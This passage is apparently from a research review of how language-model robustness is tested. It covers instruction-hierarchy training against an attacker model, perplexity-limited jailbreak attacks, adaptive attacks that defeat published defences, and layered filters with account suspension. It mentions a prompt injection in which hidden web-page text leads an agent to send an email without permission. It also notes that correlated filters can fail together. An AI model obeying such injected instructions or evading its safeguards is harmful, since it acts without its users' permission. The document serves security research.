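Suppose the developer requires every answer to include the word "kiwi". If the user asks for a single sentence, the model should follow both instructions by writing one sentence that contains "kiwi". If the user forbids the word, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the user's instruction.

Each training task has a fixed high-priority instruction and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. A second language model, the attacker, gets a limited number of attempts to fill the slot with a message that makes the first model break the instruction, and it receives the result of each attempt. The attacker can write anything in the slot, but a short program can grade the first model's answer because the correct behaviour depends only on the fixed instruction. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks, which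 they considered too ambiguous to grade this way. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, so that a model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

The table shows how GPT-5-Mini changed after this training. The second row measures behaviour when the model had a safety policy among its instructions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
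| Unsafe behaviour | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Share of chat comparisons won against an older model | 71% | 66% |

The second and third rows matter most, because the training contained no jailbreaks and no human attackers. Improvement on a small, exactly graded problem carried over to broader problems, whereas robustness inside the usual L∞ ball mostly had not. However, OpenAI trained and tested its own model, and many of the tests outside the training tasks used language models as graders. In a separate test, robustness to conflicts between the two highest-ranking sources did not improve. Tests with independent attackers, several models and human graders would show how far the result holds.

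All these proposals define failure exactly but put little or no limit on what the attacker may write. Boreiko and colleagues, including Matthias Hein, the other designer of AutoAttack, instead looked for a textual counterpart to the norm ball and chose to limit how unusual a prompt may be.

Their measure uses pairs of neighbouring tokens. From a collection of a trillion tokens, they counted how often each token follows each other one, which gives a probability P for every pair. In a window of eight tokens there are seven pairs, and the window's perplexity is

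(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

The perplexity is 1,000 if each pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 if each has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An attack counts only if its prompt's perplexity is below 38,276, a limit that about 99.9% of ordinary prompts satisfy.

A defender can enforce this limit, unlike a norm ball, because a service can measure each prompt and reject any that are too unusual. The measure is also the same for every model under attack. But the limit did little to stop the strongest attack in the study, whose average success rate was 89% without the limit and 82% when the researchers adapted the attack to it. A fluent, manipulative request is also well within the limit. The proposal makes attacks easier to compare, but researchers still need a judge to decide which ones succeeded.

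| Problem | Limit on the input | Test for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded images | Distance from the original image | Wrong label |
| Forbidden word | None | Answer contains the word |
| Instruction hierarchy | Attacker writes only the lower-priority message | A program checks the higher-priority instruction |
| Perplexity limit | Prompt must resemble ordinary text | A judge calls the answer harmful |

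The norm ball limited the input and, as long as the label stayed the same, provided an exact test for failure. Results so far suggest that the exact test is more useful for language models. Researchers can't tell whether an attack worked without one, but Guo and colleagues trained and graded a model without limiting the wording of the attacks.

### The case for facing the real problem

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that research may look less orderly now because researchers have finally started to work on real security. On this view, the norm ball was only a simplified stand-in. Researchers could have set similar limits for language models, such as attacks of a fixed length, but they mostly chose to study attackers who can write anything.

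The history of the norm ball strengthens this view. Researchers wrote thousands of papers on a problem for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attacker, and robustness to small changes often failed to protect against larger ones. Boreiko and colleagues, who favour a bounded problem, say that agreement on the norm ball brought significant progress but held back work on other threat models. A new toy problem could divert researchers in the same way, while millions of people already use the systems that need protection. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a deployed model, by contrast, can report it to the developer, who can act on it that day.

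Working on real systems hasn't produced defences that last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences it tested.

Defenders of the present approach can point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they think worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. A model that refuses 99 of 100 known jailbreaks is safer for ordinary users than one that refuses 60, but a determined attacker needs only one jailbreak that works.

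A realistic problem can also be measured exactly. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may want an AI agent to send an email without permission, and a program can check whether the agent sent it. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some test environments already measure such attacks precisely, though new tasks take a lot of work to add and the environments are only simulations. The attack on Go programs was also both realistic and exactly measurable. Researchers therefore don't always have to choose between realism and measurability, at least when the harm is something a system does rather than something it says.

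The strongest evidence for working directly on real systems would be a defence developed that way that withstood attacks from skilled people who knew how it worked and had months to break it. The case for small problems would be much stronger if defences developed on real systems kept failing while methods developed on small problems survived the same kind of attack.

### Making failures rare enough

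Developers may not need a robust model if they can surround an imperfect one with other safeguards. One filter can screen the prompt, another can screen the answer, and the company can suspend users who keep attempting attacks. If the model, the prompt filter and the answer filter each miss one attack in ten, and their errors are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three.

An attacker who can try 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

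But the calculation assumes that the filters fail independently. If they are language models trained on similar data, one disguise may fool all three, and then the risk is closer to one in ten than one in 1,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that when all the other judges in its tests were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. An attacker may also open new accounts, and nobody can suspend a user who runs an openly published model on their own computer.

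Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly protected users, but they object that such systems are complicated and partly secret, so outside researchers can't test them rigorously or repeat one another's results. They cite cases from other areas of security where preventing researchers from examining a system led to serious breaches. They also warn that rare failures matter more as models become more capable. One success in a million attempts may be tolerable if it produces an insult, but not if it produces a workable plan for a weapon.

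Whether researchers need a bounded problem therefore depends partly on the kind of harm. For common, limited harms, a company can count failures and check whether its safeguards keep them rare. The evidence for this approach would be stronger if companies let independent researchers attack complete systems and published how many attempts each success took, how often several layers failed together and how quickly the company noticed the attacks. When a single failure would be unacceptable, developers can't wait to count failures, so they have more reason to want precisely defined problems for which they can seek guarantees.
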